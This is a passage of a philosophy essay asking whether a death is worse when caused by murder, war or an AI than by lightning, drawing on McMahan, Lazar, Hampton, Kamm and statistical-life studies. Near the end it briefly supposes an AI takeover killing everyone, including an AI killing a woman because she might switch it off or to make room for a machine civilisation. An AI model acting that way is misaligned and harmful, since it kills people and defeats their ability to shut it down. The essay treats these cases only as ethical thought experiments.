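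It is also unclear what to say if the other cause is not a person. Suppose an asteroid, instead of B's missile, strikes at the same moment as A's missile. Parfit's principle is about sets of acts, and an asteroid does not act, so A no longer belongs to a group of people who together harm Mara. We could extend the principle to events and say that A's missile and the asteroid together harmed her. That seems better than denying A's responsibility for her death, since it would be strange if that responsibility depended on whether the other object was a missile or an asteroid. But joint harm would then look less like something people do together and more like a way of choosing the right life to compare with Mara's actual one.

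### Surviving alone in a ruined world

So far, the alternative to Mara's death has been either a good life or almost no life at all. A catastrophe allows for something in between. If we imagine that the asteroid strikes but Mara alone survives, she might have five poor years, scavenging in the dark with nobody to talk to. Suppose each of these years is worth 0.2 of a good year. We then get two different figures for the same death:

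- compared with no catastrophe, she loses 40;
- compared with surviving alone, she loses 5 × 0.2 = 1.

Both figures are correct. The first measures how much the catastrophe harmed her, and so how much preventing it would have been worth to her. The second measures how much a place in a bunker would be worth to her once nobody can prevent the catastrophe. People who say they would rather die at once in a nuclear war than survive it are comparing two outcomes of the war, so they can consistently think that the war itself would be a disaster for them.

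McMahan makes a similar point about Mort, a man of 30 who is dying of cancer. His doctors can give him a drug to prevent a fatal haemorrhage, but he would then live only a few more days, in agony. To decide whether to give it, they should compare his death from the haemorrhage with those few days, and they may conclude that the death would be better for him. His friends, wondering how sorry to feel for him, compare his death with a life without cancer.

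Mixing the two comparisons gives the wrong total. The catastrophe both ruins Mara's world and kills her. We can attribute 39 units of her loss to the ruin and the remaining 1 to her death, or we can count her death first and attribute all 40 to it and none to the ruin. Either way, the total is 40. But if we measure each harm as though the other were already going to happen, we attribute 1 to her death and 0 to the ruin, which leaves 39 units uncounted. McMahan finds the same problem in the case of a man who suffers severe brain damage and dies in an earthquake a week later. The brain damage seems minor if he was about to die, and the death seems minor if he was already brain-damaged, but both can't be minor. McMahan is unsure how to divide the loss between them.

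Surprisingly, the ruined world could also make Mara's death much less bad for her in Asteroid, where everyone else dies too, than in Lightning. This would follow if we always compared her death with the alternative in which she survives and everything else stays as close as possible to what happened. She would then lose 1 by dying in Asteroid and 40 by dying in Lightning.

This is true in a sense, because a lone survivor has little to live for, but it isn't what people usually mean when they ask how bad a death was. McMahan notes that when a bus kills someone, we compare his death with what would have happened if the bus had missed him, not if it had struck a glancing blow and left him brain-damaged. We tend to remove the cause and all its effects, leave the past as it was, and choose the best future that was realistically open to the person. By that standard, we remove the whole asteroid,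 and Mara loses 40 years in both cases. McMahan offers this only as a description of how people think, and does not claim to show that it is the only rational way to think. But if we are asking what the asteroid did to Mara, it would be odd to leave most of its effects in place.

### Which life should we compare hers with?

The choice of what to compare a person's actual life with matters most when a death rules out a much longer life than usual. Suppose lightning kills Mara at 40, while researchers are working on a treatment that would stop ageing. With the treatment, she would have had another 1,400 good years, which is Nick Bostrom's figure for life expectancy without ageing. Nobody outside the laboratory expects the treatment to work. We could compare her actual life with the nearest alternative, the life she could reasonably expect, or the best life possible for her.

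| Comparison life | Loss if the treatment would have worked | Loss if it would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest alternative | 1,400 | 40 |
| What she could reasonably expect | 40 | 40 |
| Best life possible | 1,400 | 1,400 |

The nearest alternative is what would have happened if the lightning had missed. Comparing her death with that alternative gives a different answer in each column, as it should if we want to know how much she lost by being struck. If the outcome depended on chance, McMahan suggests weighting each good by how likely it would have been. With a 10% chance of success, her loss would be 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176.

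Reasonable expectations explain whom we pity. McMahan gives the example of a man who badly wants to travel to distant parts of the universe. It is a misfortune for him that he can't, but we don't feel sorry for him, because nobody can. But reasonable expectations are an incomplete measure of loss. McMahan also imagines that lightning kills a scientist who alone knows how to extend human life, just as he is about to reveal it. Nobody was expecting the discovery, but the rest of us still seem to have lost something. Expectations also change. If Mara's neighbours started living for centuries, dying at 80 would soon seem early.

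Comparing a death with the best possible life captures Nagel's thought that death is bad however late it comes. But if any good life we can imagine will do, Mara loses as much as a man of 80 does, since we can imagine the treatment working for him too. We can also imagine terrible futures for both of them, and McMahan objects that imagination alone gives us no reason to choose the good ones. This comparison therefore does very little to distinguish one death from another.

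McMahan's story about Faust illustrates how losing a long future might make a death worse without making the person who dies more unfortunate overall. Faust and his friend Fred are old men who have had equally good lives. Faust drinks an elixir that gives him the body of an 18-year-old, and the next day a bus kills them both. Death is worse for Faust, because he had a second youth ahead of him. But McMahan denies that Faust is more unfortunate overall, since neither man got to enjoy a second youth. Similarly, if Mara dies just before a treatment that would have given her 1,400 years, her death is far worse for her than a death at 40 was for anyone in the Middle Ages. It does not follow that she was unluckier than a medieval woman, who never had the prospect of such a long life.

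The comparison is especially hard to specify if an AI kills her. "If the takeover had not happened" might mean that nobody had built the AI, and then she might have had 40 more years. It might also mean that the AI existed but was harmless, and if it would then have cured ageing, she loses 1,400 years. McMahan's preference for keeping the past unchanged favours the second reading, at least if a harmless AI was a realistic possibility. But if such an AI was about to cure ageing, a death by lightning would have deprived her of the same 1,400 years.

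## Is it worse for a person to be killed than to die by accident?

Once we settle which comparison life to use, Mara loses 40 good years whether lightning or a murderer kills her. Most people still think that something terrible happens in Murder that does not happen in Lightning. One explanation is that the murderer wrongs Mara, but this makes her death no worse for her. Another is that being wronged is itself bad for a person, so Mara suffers a further harm besides losing 40 years.

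The philosopher Seth Lazar defends the first explanation in *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury*. In his terms, one person injures another by breaching a duty that she has a right to have him fulfil. She has that right because she has an interest worth protecting and because she is an equal member of the moral community. An injury therefore involves both a harm, which is the setback to her interests, and a wrong, which is the disregard for her status as an equal. Lazar also calls this wrong disrespect.

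Harm and disrespect can vary independently. Suppose an attacker punches two people, breaking one person's nose but only bruising the other's cheek. Lazar thinks the first person suffers more harm, but the attacker disrespects both equally because he violates the same right. The attacker's intentions don't affect the harm, but injuring someone deliberately is more disrespectful than doing so carelessly. This view fits McMahan's observation that killing a 30-year-old does not seem more seriously wrong than killing a 40-year-old. On this view, the harm to Mara is 40 in both cases, but only Murder involves disrespect.

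Murder usually makes the outcome worse for other people too. Lazar points out that injuries frighten people, upset their plans and set an example that others may copy. But these effects occur only if other people survive and learn what happened. If the murderer makes Mara's death look like a lightning strike, nobody is frightened, though we would still think that somebody had wronged her. If a war kills everyone, nobody is left to be frightened afterwards.

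### Could being wronged be a further harm?

Perhaps people have an interest in others respecting them, and a murderer sets back this interest as well as the victim's interest in staying alive. If the extra setback is worth w, Mara's death scores 40 in Lightning and 40 + w in Murder. This view is attractive because we would need only one kind of moral reason, and could explain what is bad about murder entirely by what is bad for its victims.

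To see how large w might be, suppose that Mara will die either by lightning at 39 or by murder at 40, and that either death would come without pain or warning. If w is greater than 1, lightning at 39 is better for her, and a friend who cared only about her good should hope for it. But it is hard to believe that she should give up a year of life to avoid a murder she will never notice. w could instead be tiny, perhaps equal to an afternoon of life, but then w would do little to explain why murder is so serious.

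Lazar argues that an interest in respect would have to be very different from our other interests. Someone with terrible self-esteem might think she deserved to be attacked, but attacking her is as disrespectful as attacking anyone else, so the interest can't depend on what she feels or wants. We also couldn't weigh it against other goods in the usual way, because if a serious interest is worth 100 and a moment's amusement is worth 0.01, amusing 10,001 people outweighs the serious interest. And if disrespect is just another bad thing to minimise, we should violate one person's rights whenever this prevents two equally serious violations. In the film *Minority Report*, a system that prevents thousands of murders depends on the murder of one psychic's mother. Lazar expects most of us to think this murder was wrong anyway.

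He concludes that calling disrespect a harm gains us nothing. This is a good objection to the claim that *everything* wrong with murder is bad for the victim. It is less effective against someone who thinks that being wronged is slightly bad for us and that we also have rights nobody may trade away. They can agree with Lazar about the amused crowd and still give w a small positive value.

### Jean Hampton's account of moral injury

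The philosopher Jean Hampton gave a more specific account of what a wrongdoer does to a victim, which Gero (2010) reconstructs in *Moral Injury and the Puzzle of Immunity-Violation*. Hampton starts from the Kantian idea that all human beings have equal value, which no act can reduce. That value entitles them to certain kinds of treatment. She adds that actions have meanings, which depend on social rules. For example, beckoning with your palm up is usually polite in most of the United States but disrespectful in China. Someone who deliberately disregards a victim's entitlements denies that the victim has the value they rest on, and this makes the victim appear worth less than he or she is. Hampton calls the resulting damage moral injury.

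Hampton compares moral injury to burning the Book of Kells, a precious medieval manuscript, which would deny that the book deserves care. In her main example, a white farmer tortured and burned a Black farmhand and his four sons. The farmer damaged what Hampton calls the *realisation* of their value by taking away their lives and control of their own bodies. He also damaged its *acknowledgement* by encouraging other people, and even the victims, to believe that the victims lacked the worth of persons. Gero notes that the farmer could have seriously damaged the acknowledgement of their value just by spitting on them in public. Hampton's theory was part of a defence of retributive punishment, which she thought could repair moral injury by reasserting the victim's value.

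The murderer seems to damage the realisation of Mara's value, since she was entitled to go on living. But the damage consists of the same 40 years that she loses in Lightning, so we can't count it as an additional harm. Damage to the acknowledgement of her value would be additional, but it depends on how she appears to somebody. If the murderer passes her death off as an accident, the murder encourages hardly anyone to think less of her. And if a war kills everyone, there are no witnesses left, but it would be strange if killing the witnesses made the injury smaller.

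Gero accepts a weakened version of Hampton's account but thinks we also need another kind of wrong. Following Elizabeth Anderson and Richard Pildes, he argues that an act can wrong someone by expressing an inappropriate attitude towards her value, whether or not it does any damage. This explains how a secret murder or a war with no survivors can wrong its victims. However, a wrong that does no damage isn't a further harm to Mara, which supports Lazar's separation of wrong from harm.

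### A victim who never knows

Mara dies without warning, so she never learns that anyone has wronged her, but the wrong may still be bad for her. Nagel's example of a man whose friends mock him behind his back suggests that we can suffer misfortunes we never discover.

But Nagel's man spends years in friendships that are not what he takes them to be, and much of his life would have been different if his friends had been loyal. If Mara had still died at noon but had not been murdered, nothing in her life before noon need have been different. But it matters who the murderer is. If her husband kills her after plotting for a year, then for that year her marriage was not what she thought it was, and this might be as bad for her as the mockery is for Nagel's man. It would have been nearly as bad if lightning had killed her before her husband could. She suffers no such misfortune if a stranger kills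 her on impulse, or in most cases if a soldier or a machine kills her.

Sušnik distinguishes what is bad for a person from what is bad for her life. Perhaps a murder makes the victim's life a worse one, as a bad last page can make a novel worse, even if being murdered is no worse for her than dying by accident. Even so, most of us would not give up much to die by accident rather than by murder.

### If the victim has no reason to care, why should morality?

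Suppose, then, that being murdered is no worse for Mara than being killed by lightning. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks facts like this are a problem for anyone who believes that the difference between doing and allowing harm matters in itself.

In his example, Maria's and Wilfred's lives are both in danger. In one case, she can save only one of them. In the other, she can save herself only by running him over. Many people think that Maria may save herself in the first case but must die rather than run Wilfred over in the second.

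Carlsmith asks us to suppose that Wilfred doesn't care whether a bystander causes the avalanche that crushes him or merely fails to save him from it. He minds losing his life and the people he loves. Carlsmith thinks Wilfred is making no mistake. If you spent money to ensure that, if an avalanche crushed him, somebody had only allowed it and not caused it, you would be doing him no favour. It would be better to give the money to his children.

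Suppose that Maria sees Wilfred on the road ahead but can't yet tell which case she is in. If she can survive only by running him over, she must let herself die, but if she only has to leave him to die, she may save herself. The difference must therefore be extremely important, and Carlsmith asks to whom. It doesn't seem to be Wilfred, and it is unlikely to be Maria, since it is hard to think of any interest of hers that would be worth more to her than her life. Wilfred might have a stronger claim against being killed than against being left to die, whether or not anyone has reason to care, but then morality would demand enormous sacrifices for something that matters to nobody, which Carlsmith finds alienating.

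One reply is that Wilfred has reason to care about being *wronged*, even if it makes him no worse off. Carlsmith thinks this is circular. If killing Wilfred wrongs him in a way that letting him die would not, the distinction between killing and letting die must already matter, so we can't use the wrong to explain why it matters.

It is also hard to draw the line between killing and letting die. In one of McMahan's cases, your financial adviser wrongly believes that you want to donate money that would save someone's life, and you call him to stop the payment. It is unclear whether you have killed that person or let them die, and it would be odd if much depended on the answer.

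Carlsmith allows that some moral distinctions can matter even if they make no difference to how good the outcome is. He grants that a strong rule against killing might be justified because we all live better together under it, and he does not object to giving special weight to one's own family. He also takes seriously the strong intuitions against his view.

To apply the objection to Mara, suppose a neighbour sees the storm coming and could easily call her indoors, but keeps quiet because he wants her dead. Mara plausibly has no reason to prefer his letting her die to his killing her. She may well have reason to care that he wants her dead, but he wants that in both cases. The objection therefore threatens the distinction between killing and letting die more than the one between malice and accident.

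### Rights as standing

Kamm and Nagel give a different account of whom the distinction matters to. They think rights express a person's standing rather than her welfare. Kamm calls this standing inviolability. Roughly, the harder it is to justify harming someone for the sake of others, the more inviolable she is.

Suppose we could save five people by killing a sixth. If this is permissible, others may kill any of the six when enough lives are at stake. If it is impermissible, others may not kill any of them for this reason, including the five who die. A person's inviolability depends on what others may do to her, not on what they actually do. So the rule that protects Wilfred reflects a standing that Maria also has, and doesn't give his welfare extra weight.

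This also helps explain Mara's case. The murderer treats her as someone he may kill, but that doesn't make it permissible to kill her. Her moral standing is the same after Murder as after Lightning, although in Murder somebody has disregarded it. We can therefore say that the murderer does something terrible to her without having to identify anything about her that he lowers.

Being inviolable can lower a person's chance of survival, though. Suppose the six people don't yet know who will be the one and who will be among the five. If killing the one is permissible and people do it, each of them has a 1/6 chance of dying. If nobody may do it, each has a 5/6 chance. Someone who cared only about surviving would choose to be less inviolable. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has also pointed out that as people become more inviolable, they become less "saveable", since others may do less to rescue them.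 It is not obvious why being inviolable should give people a higher standing than being saveable. And even if it would be good to be inviolable, it doesn't follow that we are.

### Should victims of injustice come first?

If a wrong makes no difference to how bad a death is for the victim, it might still affect what the rest of us should do. Imagine two patients with equally dangerous injuries, one from lightning and one from an attacker, and a doctor who can treat only one of them. Duus-Otterström and Page (2023), in *Defeating Wrongdoing*, consider four arguments for giving priority to victims of unjust harm over victims of bad luck, and reject three of them:

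- Victims of unjust harm suffer more.
- Giving them priority helps to prevent unjust harm in future.
- It is good for the perpetrators if their victims come first.
- It is impersonally better if victims of unjust harm come first.

The first three have clear weaknesses. Some victims of attacks suffer more than victims of accidents, but others suffer less, and if suffering is what matters, the doctor should treat whoever is suffering more. The doctor's choice may not deter anyone. If it does, the benefit goes to future victims, and the doctor might help them more by giving the police a good description of the attacker. It may be good for the perpetrator if somebody undoes the damage he has done, but this seems a poor reason to leave the other patient untreated.

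Duus-Otterström and Page accept the fourth argument. They think corrective justice, or putting right what wrongdoers have done, has impersonal value, so we have a reason to secure it whether or not this is better for anyone. How this reason applies to someone depends on their relation to the wrongdoing. The attacker, for example, presumably has more reason to help his victim than a passing doctor does. Other considerations can outweigh this reason, including how much harm we could relieve. If the attacker has broken one patient's arm and lightning has stopped the other's heart, the doctor should treat the heart.

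This argument does not imply that the attacker's victim is worse off, so someone who holds the person-affecting view can't accept it. It also applies to Mara only in a limited way, because nobody can give her back her years once she is dead. Priority would help her only while a rescue was still possible. And if a war kills everyone, there will be nobody left to put anything right.

The lightning victim could also complain that the priority is arbitrary. Osben (2022), in *Rectification Versus Aid*, considers this complaint in cases where the state is the wrongdoer and a victim of bad luck is just as badly off through no fault of her own. Osben still defends a qualified version of the view that the state owes more to those it has wrongfully harmed. This view is easier to accept than a general priority, because we are used to the idea that people should repair the damage they cause.

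A similar question comes up in the debate over abortion. In *The Scourges*, Calum Miller estimates that there are about 140 million miscarriages a year, probably several times the number of abortions. Critics ask why people who believe embryos have a right to life put so much more effort into preventing abortions than miscarriages. Miller replies that the wrongness of killing is largely unrelated to the badness of death, so different norms apply to killing and to failing to save a life. But even if killing is especially wrong for the killer, we need a further argument to show that everybody else has more reason to prevent killings than natural deaths.

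### Should bystanders stop a wrong that does good?

Philosophers test this further step with wrongs that have good results, because in an ordinary murder we already have ample reason to save the victim. In Segev's *Should We Prevent Deontological Wrongdoing?*, one man is about to push another in front of a runaway trolley, which will kill him but save five people further down the track. If this is wrong, it seems that a bystander should offer the first man a drink that would put him to sleep and make him forget the whole thing.

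Segev points out that common theories of why the push is wrong do not support this. On these theories, it is wrong to do harm, to intend it, or to use a person as a means. The bystander can keep the drink to herself without doing any of these things. If she keeps it, five people will live and only one will die, so these theories seem to imply that offering the drink would be wrong.

In *Should We Prevent Optimific Wrongs?* (2016), Andreas Mogensen argues that there is a plausible case for letting others carry out wrongs that have the best results. To reject this, we would need to think we always have some reason to prevent a wrong act beyond our reasons to prevent harm to its victim, and Mogensen thinks it is a mistake to value the prevention of wrong acts in this way. An intermediate position is that we might not generally do wrong by failing to step in, but in some cases we might still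 be forbidden to hold back for the reason that the killing would bring about the best outcome.

Philosophers also disagree about what bystanders should hope for. Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) that deontologists, who think some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, can't give a satisfactory answer. In his example, five murderers are each about to kill a different person, and Protagonist may be able to stop them by killing someone else. To illustrate Chappell's argument, we can give each ordinary murder a score of −1.

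| Outcome | What Protagonist does | Deaths | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Killings | Nothing | 5 | −5 |
| One Killing | Kills one person and saves the five | 1 | ? |
| Failed Prevention | Kills one person, but the five die anyway | 6 | −6 or better |
| Six Killings | Kills one person for fun, and the five die too | 6 | −6 |

If each murder counts as −1, Five Killings scores −5 and Six Killings scores −6. Failed Prevention can't be worse than Six Killings, because the same people die and Protagonist at least meant well, so it scores at least −6. One Killing is the same as Failed Prevention except that it spares five people, so it must be better by more than a single murder and score above −5. But if bystanders should prefer that Protagonist not act wrongly, they should prefer Five Killings to One Killing, so One Killing must score below −5, which contradicts the earlier result.

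The philosopher Kieran Setiya, who accepts constraints on killing, defends the preference for Five Killings. He thinks that if we could save the five only by wrongly killing someone else, the situation is already as bad as if they were going to die, and killing another person makes it worse. Chappell objects that if the situation is already that bad once the five are in danger, it hardly matters whether Protagonist's attempt succeeds. But it clearly matters to the five and to everyone else.

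Deontologists can avoid the contradiction by denying that bystanders should share Protagonist's priorities. In *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it*, Chappell calls this "quiet" deontology, as opposed to "robust" deontology. On this view, killing the one person is wrong, but we may hope that Protagonist does it. Chappell doubts that wrongness would matter much if everyone had good reason to hope that people would act wrongly. However, a person might owe Mara a duty not to kill her that the rest of us do not share, much as a promise binds only the person who made it.

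Everyone agrees that a bystander should prevent Mara's murder, since nothing good comes of it. The disagreement is about whether the bystander has more reason to save her from a murderer than from lightning. Mogensen's view is that the bystander has no more reason, other things being equal. On that view, there would also be no more reason to prevent a war than to deflect an asteroid that would kill the same people. Duus-Otterström and Page could agree, because the reason they propose is about repairing wrongs that have already happened.

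### Asteroids, soldiers and people who fall out of windows

An asteroid has no duties, so it cannot wrong Mara. But if a space agency could have diverted the asteroid and its officials decided not to bother, they might have wronged her. They would be letting her die, but they may owe her protection from asteroids.

A soldier who launches a warhead in an unjust war wrongs Mara even if he has never heard of her. Similarly, Lazar argues that a careless person disregards his victim's rights even though he doesn't select the victim. Cases in which the killer is not responsible for what he does are harder.

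McMahan (2018), *Nonresponsible Killers*, describes a boy of about 12 whom an army has abducted, brutalised, lied to and drugged. The boy is about to kill a soldier fighting in a just war. McMahan argues that the soldier normally may not kill the boy to save only himself, because the boy has done nothing to forfeit his right not to be killed and his death would not be a lesser evil than the soldier's.

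The philosopher Helen Frowe disagrees. She thinks it is worse to kill an innocent person to use her than to kill her to remove a threat, and that killing the boy only removes a threat. McMahan replies with a case where you are fleeing a murderer across a narrow bridge. A hiker is in your way, and you could escape by shaking her off. This would remove an obstacle without using her, but it still seems wrong. Frowe counts the hiker as a different kind of threat, because her presence adds to the danger. McMahan answers that, whatever we call her, we have found no reason why killing the boy should be easier to justify.

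The boy's innocence affects whom Mara could complain about, but it doesn't make it acceptable for him to kill her. Lazar discusses a man who is pushed out of a window and breaks a woman's collarbone when he lands on her. The man harms her, but Lazar thinks the person who pushed him is the one who wrongs her, since the falling man had no control over where he landed. Similarly, Mara's complaint would be against the people who abducted and drugged the boy.

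On Judith Jarvis Thomson's view, a man blown out of a window by the wind would violate your right not to be killed if he landed on you and killed you, though nobody would be to blame. As Bowen (2025) notes in *In defense of no one*, she held that this is what makes it permissible to kill him in self-defence. Lazar would say that nobody would wrong you. Thomson's view makes self-defence easier to explain, but Lazar's fits better with the idea that a wrong involves disrespect, since a man who falls by accident shows you none.

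On Lazar's view, a victim has no complaint against a killer who wasn't responsible for the death, and has a complaint against someone else only if that person was responsible. If a hiker calls out to a friend and sets off an avalanche that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, her victim has no complaint against anyone. The same may be true of Mara if the driver who kills her was driving perfectly carefully. It would still be callous of him to treat her death as none of his business. He might owe her family an explanation and a visit, even if he owes them no apology for a wrong.

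### A reckless developer

Now suppose a developer releases an AI that he believes has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and it does. He doesn't intend anyone's death, but he foresees that it might happen, could have kept the AI switched off, and hasn't asked Mara for permission.

Consent can affect whether harming someone violates their rights. A boxer who knocks out his opponent in a legal match does not violate her rights, because she has waived them. Mara has not waived hers, and the developer can't consent on her behalf, even though he exposes himself and his family to the same risk.

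But imposing a risk without consent can't always be wrong, or it would be wrong to drive to work or fly a plane over a city. We might instead ask whether imposing the risk improved each person's prospects beforehand. Suppose a disease will kill 5 in every 1,000 people. Adding a drug to the water supply would prevent all of these deaths, but the drug itself would kill 1 in every 1,000. Everyone's chance of survival improves, although nobody has agreed to take the drug. Those it kills might still object that the authorities should have asked them, but it is harder for them to argue that the risk was unreasonable.

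On this way of thinking, whether it is permissible to kill someone may depend on whether we know who it will be. Take the man on the bridge and the five people on the track, and suppose that none of the six knows which of them is on the bridge. If someone pushes whoever is there, each of them has a 1/6 chance of dying instead of 5/6. Pushing improves everyone's prospects, so some philosophers conclude that it is permissible in this case, though not if we know who is on the bridge. Others find this hard to accept, because a particular person is already on the bridge and is certain to die if pushed, even if nobody knows who it is.

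Similarly, perhaps the 5% reflected only what the developer didn't know, and the AI he had built was bound to kill everyone. Then the release gave Mara no real chance of surviving, even if he reasonably believed he was taking a 5% risk with her life. His evidence seems a better guide than the facts to how badly he behaved, but even a 5% risk is hard to defend unless Mara stood to gain something that could make up for it.

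Suppose instead that the developer is lucky and Mara lives to 80. Maheshwari contrasts cases like this, in which an imposed risk never materialises, with cases in which it does. The release reduced Mara's expected good years by 0.05 × 40 = 2, but in fact she lost none. It seems wrong to say that the developer did nothing objectionable to her just because he was lucky. However, on Lazar's account, every violation of a right damages some interest. He says that to defend a right against harmless trespass, we must find an interest that the trespasser damages, such as an interest in controlling who uses our property. Mara might similarly have an interest in deciding for herself which serious risks to run.

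If she does, the developer wrongs her when he releases the AI, whether or not it kills her. Her death would add enormously to the harm but little to the disrespect, just as a punch that breaks someone's nose is no more disrespectful than one that bruises it.

### A machine as the killer

The AI itself can wrong Mara only if it is a moral agent, which roughly means that it can recognise moral reasons and act on them. If it isn't, it has no duties to her and can no more wrong her than an asteroid can, even if it plans her death in detail.

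Her complaint would then have to be against people. Some philosophers argue that nobody may be responsible, because the makers of a machine that learns can't always predict what it will do, and we can't hold them responsible for what they couldn't predict. That may be right about a harm nobody foresaw, but it is a poor excuse for our developer, who put the chance of disaster at 5%. People can be responsible for a disaster they knew might happen, even if they couldn't predict exactly how it would happen.

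The developer might point out that a rival would have released a similar AI a month later. This affects how much difference his own act made to Mara, but Parfit's idea of joint harm still applies. If she would have lived had neither developer released an AI, they harm her together, and each can wrong her by taking part.

If the AI is a moral agent, then the AI itself can wrong Mara. This would not excuse the developer, any more than a soldier's guilt excuses the general who sent him into an unjust war. But if the developer trained the AI so that it could not act otherwise, the AI might be more like the drugged boy, and the blame would fall mainly on the developer. Hampton's account is hard to apply here, because the meaning of an act depends on social rules, and we have few settled rules about what a killing by a machine expresses.

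The AI's reasons for killing Mara could also matter. If Frowe is right, the AI would wrong her more seriously by killing her to use her in an experiment than by killing her because she might switch it off. In Successor, the AI might kill her to make room for a worthwhile machine civilisation. If Mara is inviolable in Kamm's sense, this would wrong her even if that civilisation is better than ours.

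## Do people judge a death by its cause, and should policy follow them?

Philosophers disagree about whether Mara has any reason to prefer lightning to murder. Governments face a practical version of this question, since they must decide how much to spend on preventing different kinds of death. They could ask how much people would pay to avoid each kind. If people would pay twice as much to avoid dying in a terrorist attack as in a flood, they may think the attack is a worse way to die. But anger at terrorists or fear of further attacks could also explain the difference.

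### The value of a statistical life

Economists turn these payments into the value of a statistical life, which Scotton and Taylor, in *Valuing risk reductions*, describe as the monetary benefit of reducing the probability of death. Suppose 100,000 people each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $65 to remove it. Removing it would prevent one death on average, and together they would pay

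100,000 × $65 = $6.5 million

The value of a statistical life is therefore $6.5 million. *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks* (Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues, 2010) reports that the best available estimates average about the same. If the same people would each pay $130 to remove an equal risk of dying in a terrorist attack, the value rises to $13 million, a terrorism premium of 100%.

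The $6.5 million figure describes how people trade money for small reductions in risk when nobody knows who will die. The name is misleading because the figure is not the price at which Mara would agree to die at noon. Researchers estimate it by asking people or by looking at their choices, such as how much extra pay they require to take a dangerous job.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2013), in *The value of a statistical life*, defends using these figures in some cases, such as when the people a regulation protects also pay for it. If removing a risk is worth $65 to each person but the regulation charges each of them $100, it forces them to buy something they don't think is worth the price. This is a good reason to care what people would pay, but it doesn't show that when they would pay more to avoid one cause of death, the reason is that the death is worse.

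The answers can also be insensitive to the number of deaths. In a 1998 study by Beattie and colleagues, about half the participants said they would pay the same for a road improvement that prevented 15 deaths a year as for one that prevented 5, even after the researchers pointed this out and let them change their answers. If tripling the number of deaths prevented makes no difference to what someone would pay, we should be careful about reading much into a premium of 20% or 50%.

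### Terrorism, natural disasters and car crashes

In 2009, the economist W. Kip Viscusi published a study in which a nationally representative sample of Americans chose between policies that would prevent different kinds of death. He compared terrorism and natural disasters indirectly, by measuring each against traffic deaths. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *Study by W. Kip Viscusi looks at values assigned to fatalities*, people valued preventing terrorism deaths almost twice as much as preventing natural disaster deaths. The difference remained after he accounted for how risky people thought each hazard was.

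This looks like evidence that people think Murder is worse than Lightning. But Viscusi also found that people valued preventing traffic deaths about as much as preventing terrorism deaths. Drivers who cause crashes rarely mean to kill anyone. If people cared more about terrorism because terrorists kill on purpose, we would expect them to value preventing terrorism deaths more than preventing traffic deaths.

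Natural disasters may be the unusual category. In Viscusi's data, people who had lived through a hurricane gave more weight to disaster deaths than other people did, perhaps because they found it easier to imagine themselves or their neighbours among the victims. Others might think that people who live on a flood plain have accepted the risk, but the result doesn't show whether they think this.

Robinson and colleagues suggest that the usual value of a statistical life might double for terrorism, because people may find terrorism more dreadful and ambiguous, and less voluntary and controllable, than the workplace risks used in many estimates of that value. This is compatible with Viscusi's result because he compared terrorism with different risks, and whether terrorism has a premium depends partly on the comparison.

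### Blame and the names of causes

To look more directly at blame, British researchers gave 313 people pairs of descriptions of deaths and asked, "Which is worse?" Each description stated how many people died, how old they were, how ill they were beforehand and for how long, and who was most to blame. Participants first judged the pairs without knowing the causes, then judged some of the pairs again with the causes named.

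In one pair of descriptions, 68% of participants thought deaths from work-related cancers were worse than deaths of car drivers before they knew the causes. The figure rose to 90% when the researchers revealed them, although there were always fewer cancer deaths. In another pair, the share who rated asbestos deaths "much worse" than deaths from smoking rose from 28% to 52% when participants learned the causes. Many of them explained that smokers had a choice, or that nobody had warned the asbestos victims.

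Blame clearly matters to people, but the descriptions had already stated who was to blame. The word "asbestos" must have made the blame seem greater or brought something else to mind. The asbestos victims were also more ill before they died, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of blame. A better experiment would describe two groups who lose the same years in the same way, and vary only whether nature or a person is responsible.

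Asking which deaths are worse is also ambiguous, because participants could be judging how much the victims lost, how bad the outcome was or how badly somebody behaved. One participant wanted to put more resources into stopping speeding drivers but thought that the deaths of rail passengers were worse for the people concerned, and a single rating can't record both judgments.

### Is there a cancer premium?

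Some regulators have placed a higher value on preventing deaths from cancer than deaths from other causes. According to *Dread and latency impacts on a VSL for cancer risk reductions* (2016), Britain's Health and Safety Executive valued preventing a cancer death twice as highly as preventing a road death, while the European Union recommended multiplying the standard value by 1.5 for cancer. The main reason for the higher values is that people who die of cancer usually go through a long period of illness and dread.

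The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) valued each cancer death that a new arsenic standard would prevent at $6.1 million. Its advisers endorsed this as a central estimate but thought people were likely to place a higher value on preventing cancer deaths than other deaths. According to *Estimated values of avoiding cancer risks by cancer site and population*, regulators normally apply the value of a statistical life to the deaths they expect to prevent, and economists still debate whether cancer deaths need a higher value.

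Estimates of the cancer premium vary a great deal. In *Assessing Whether There Is a Cancer Premium*, Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2014) used a large, nationally representative US sample to value an expected case of cancer ten years from now at $10.85 million, 21% more than the median value for sudden deaths. That premium is smaller than those British and American policymakers had considered. According to *All cancers are not created equal*, three studies, including this one, found evidence of a premium, but three others found no significant difference, the most recent in 2020.

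*Dread and Risk Elimination Premium for the Value of a Statistical Life* (2019) gives much larger figures. Here are its results if we set the value of preventing a road death at 1:

| Cause of death | Relative value |
|---|---|
| Road accident | 1.00 |
| Sudden cardiac arrest | 1.73 |
| Cancer | 1.92 to 2.13 |
| ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses people | 2.18 |

The length of the illness could help to explain why people would pay the most to avoid ALS. But it can't explain why they would pay 73% more to avoid a sudden cardiac arrest than a road accident, since both usually kill quickly. The premium was also higher for cancers that killed sooner after diagnosis, and we would expect the opposite if people mainly wanted to avoid a long illness. Perhaps they want time to prepare, or think they can avoid a crash by driving carefully. In either case, the premium for cancer doesn't just measure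 how much cancer patients suffer.

Some of the premium may reflect pain before death, which is bad for the victim. But even a month painful enough to cancel out a good year would add only 2.5% to Mara's loss, so her illness would have to be much longer or much worse to justify paying twice as much.

### Which premiums should governments accept?

Sunstein (1997) argues in *Bad Deaths* that people pay more to avoid deaths that they especially dread, can't control, face involuntarily or think are unfairly distributed. This helps explain why they demand regulation, but he thinks some of the judgments rest on confusion and selective attention.

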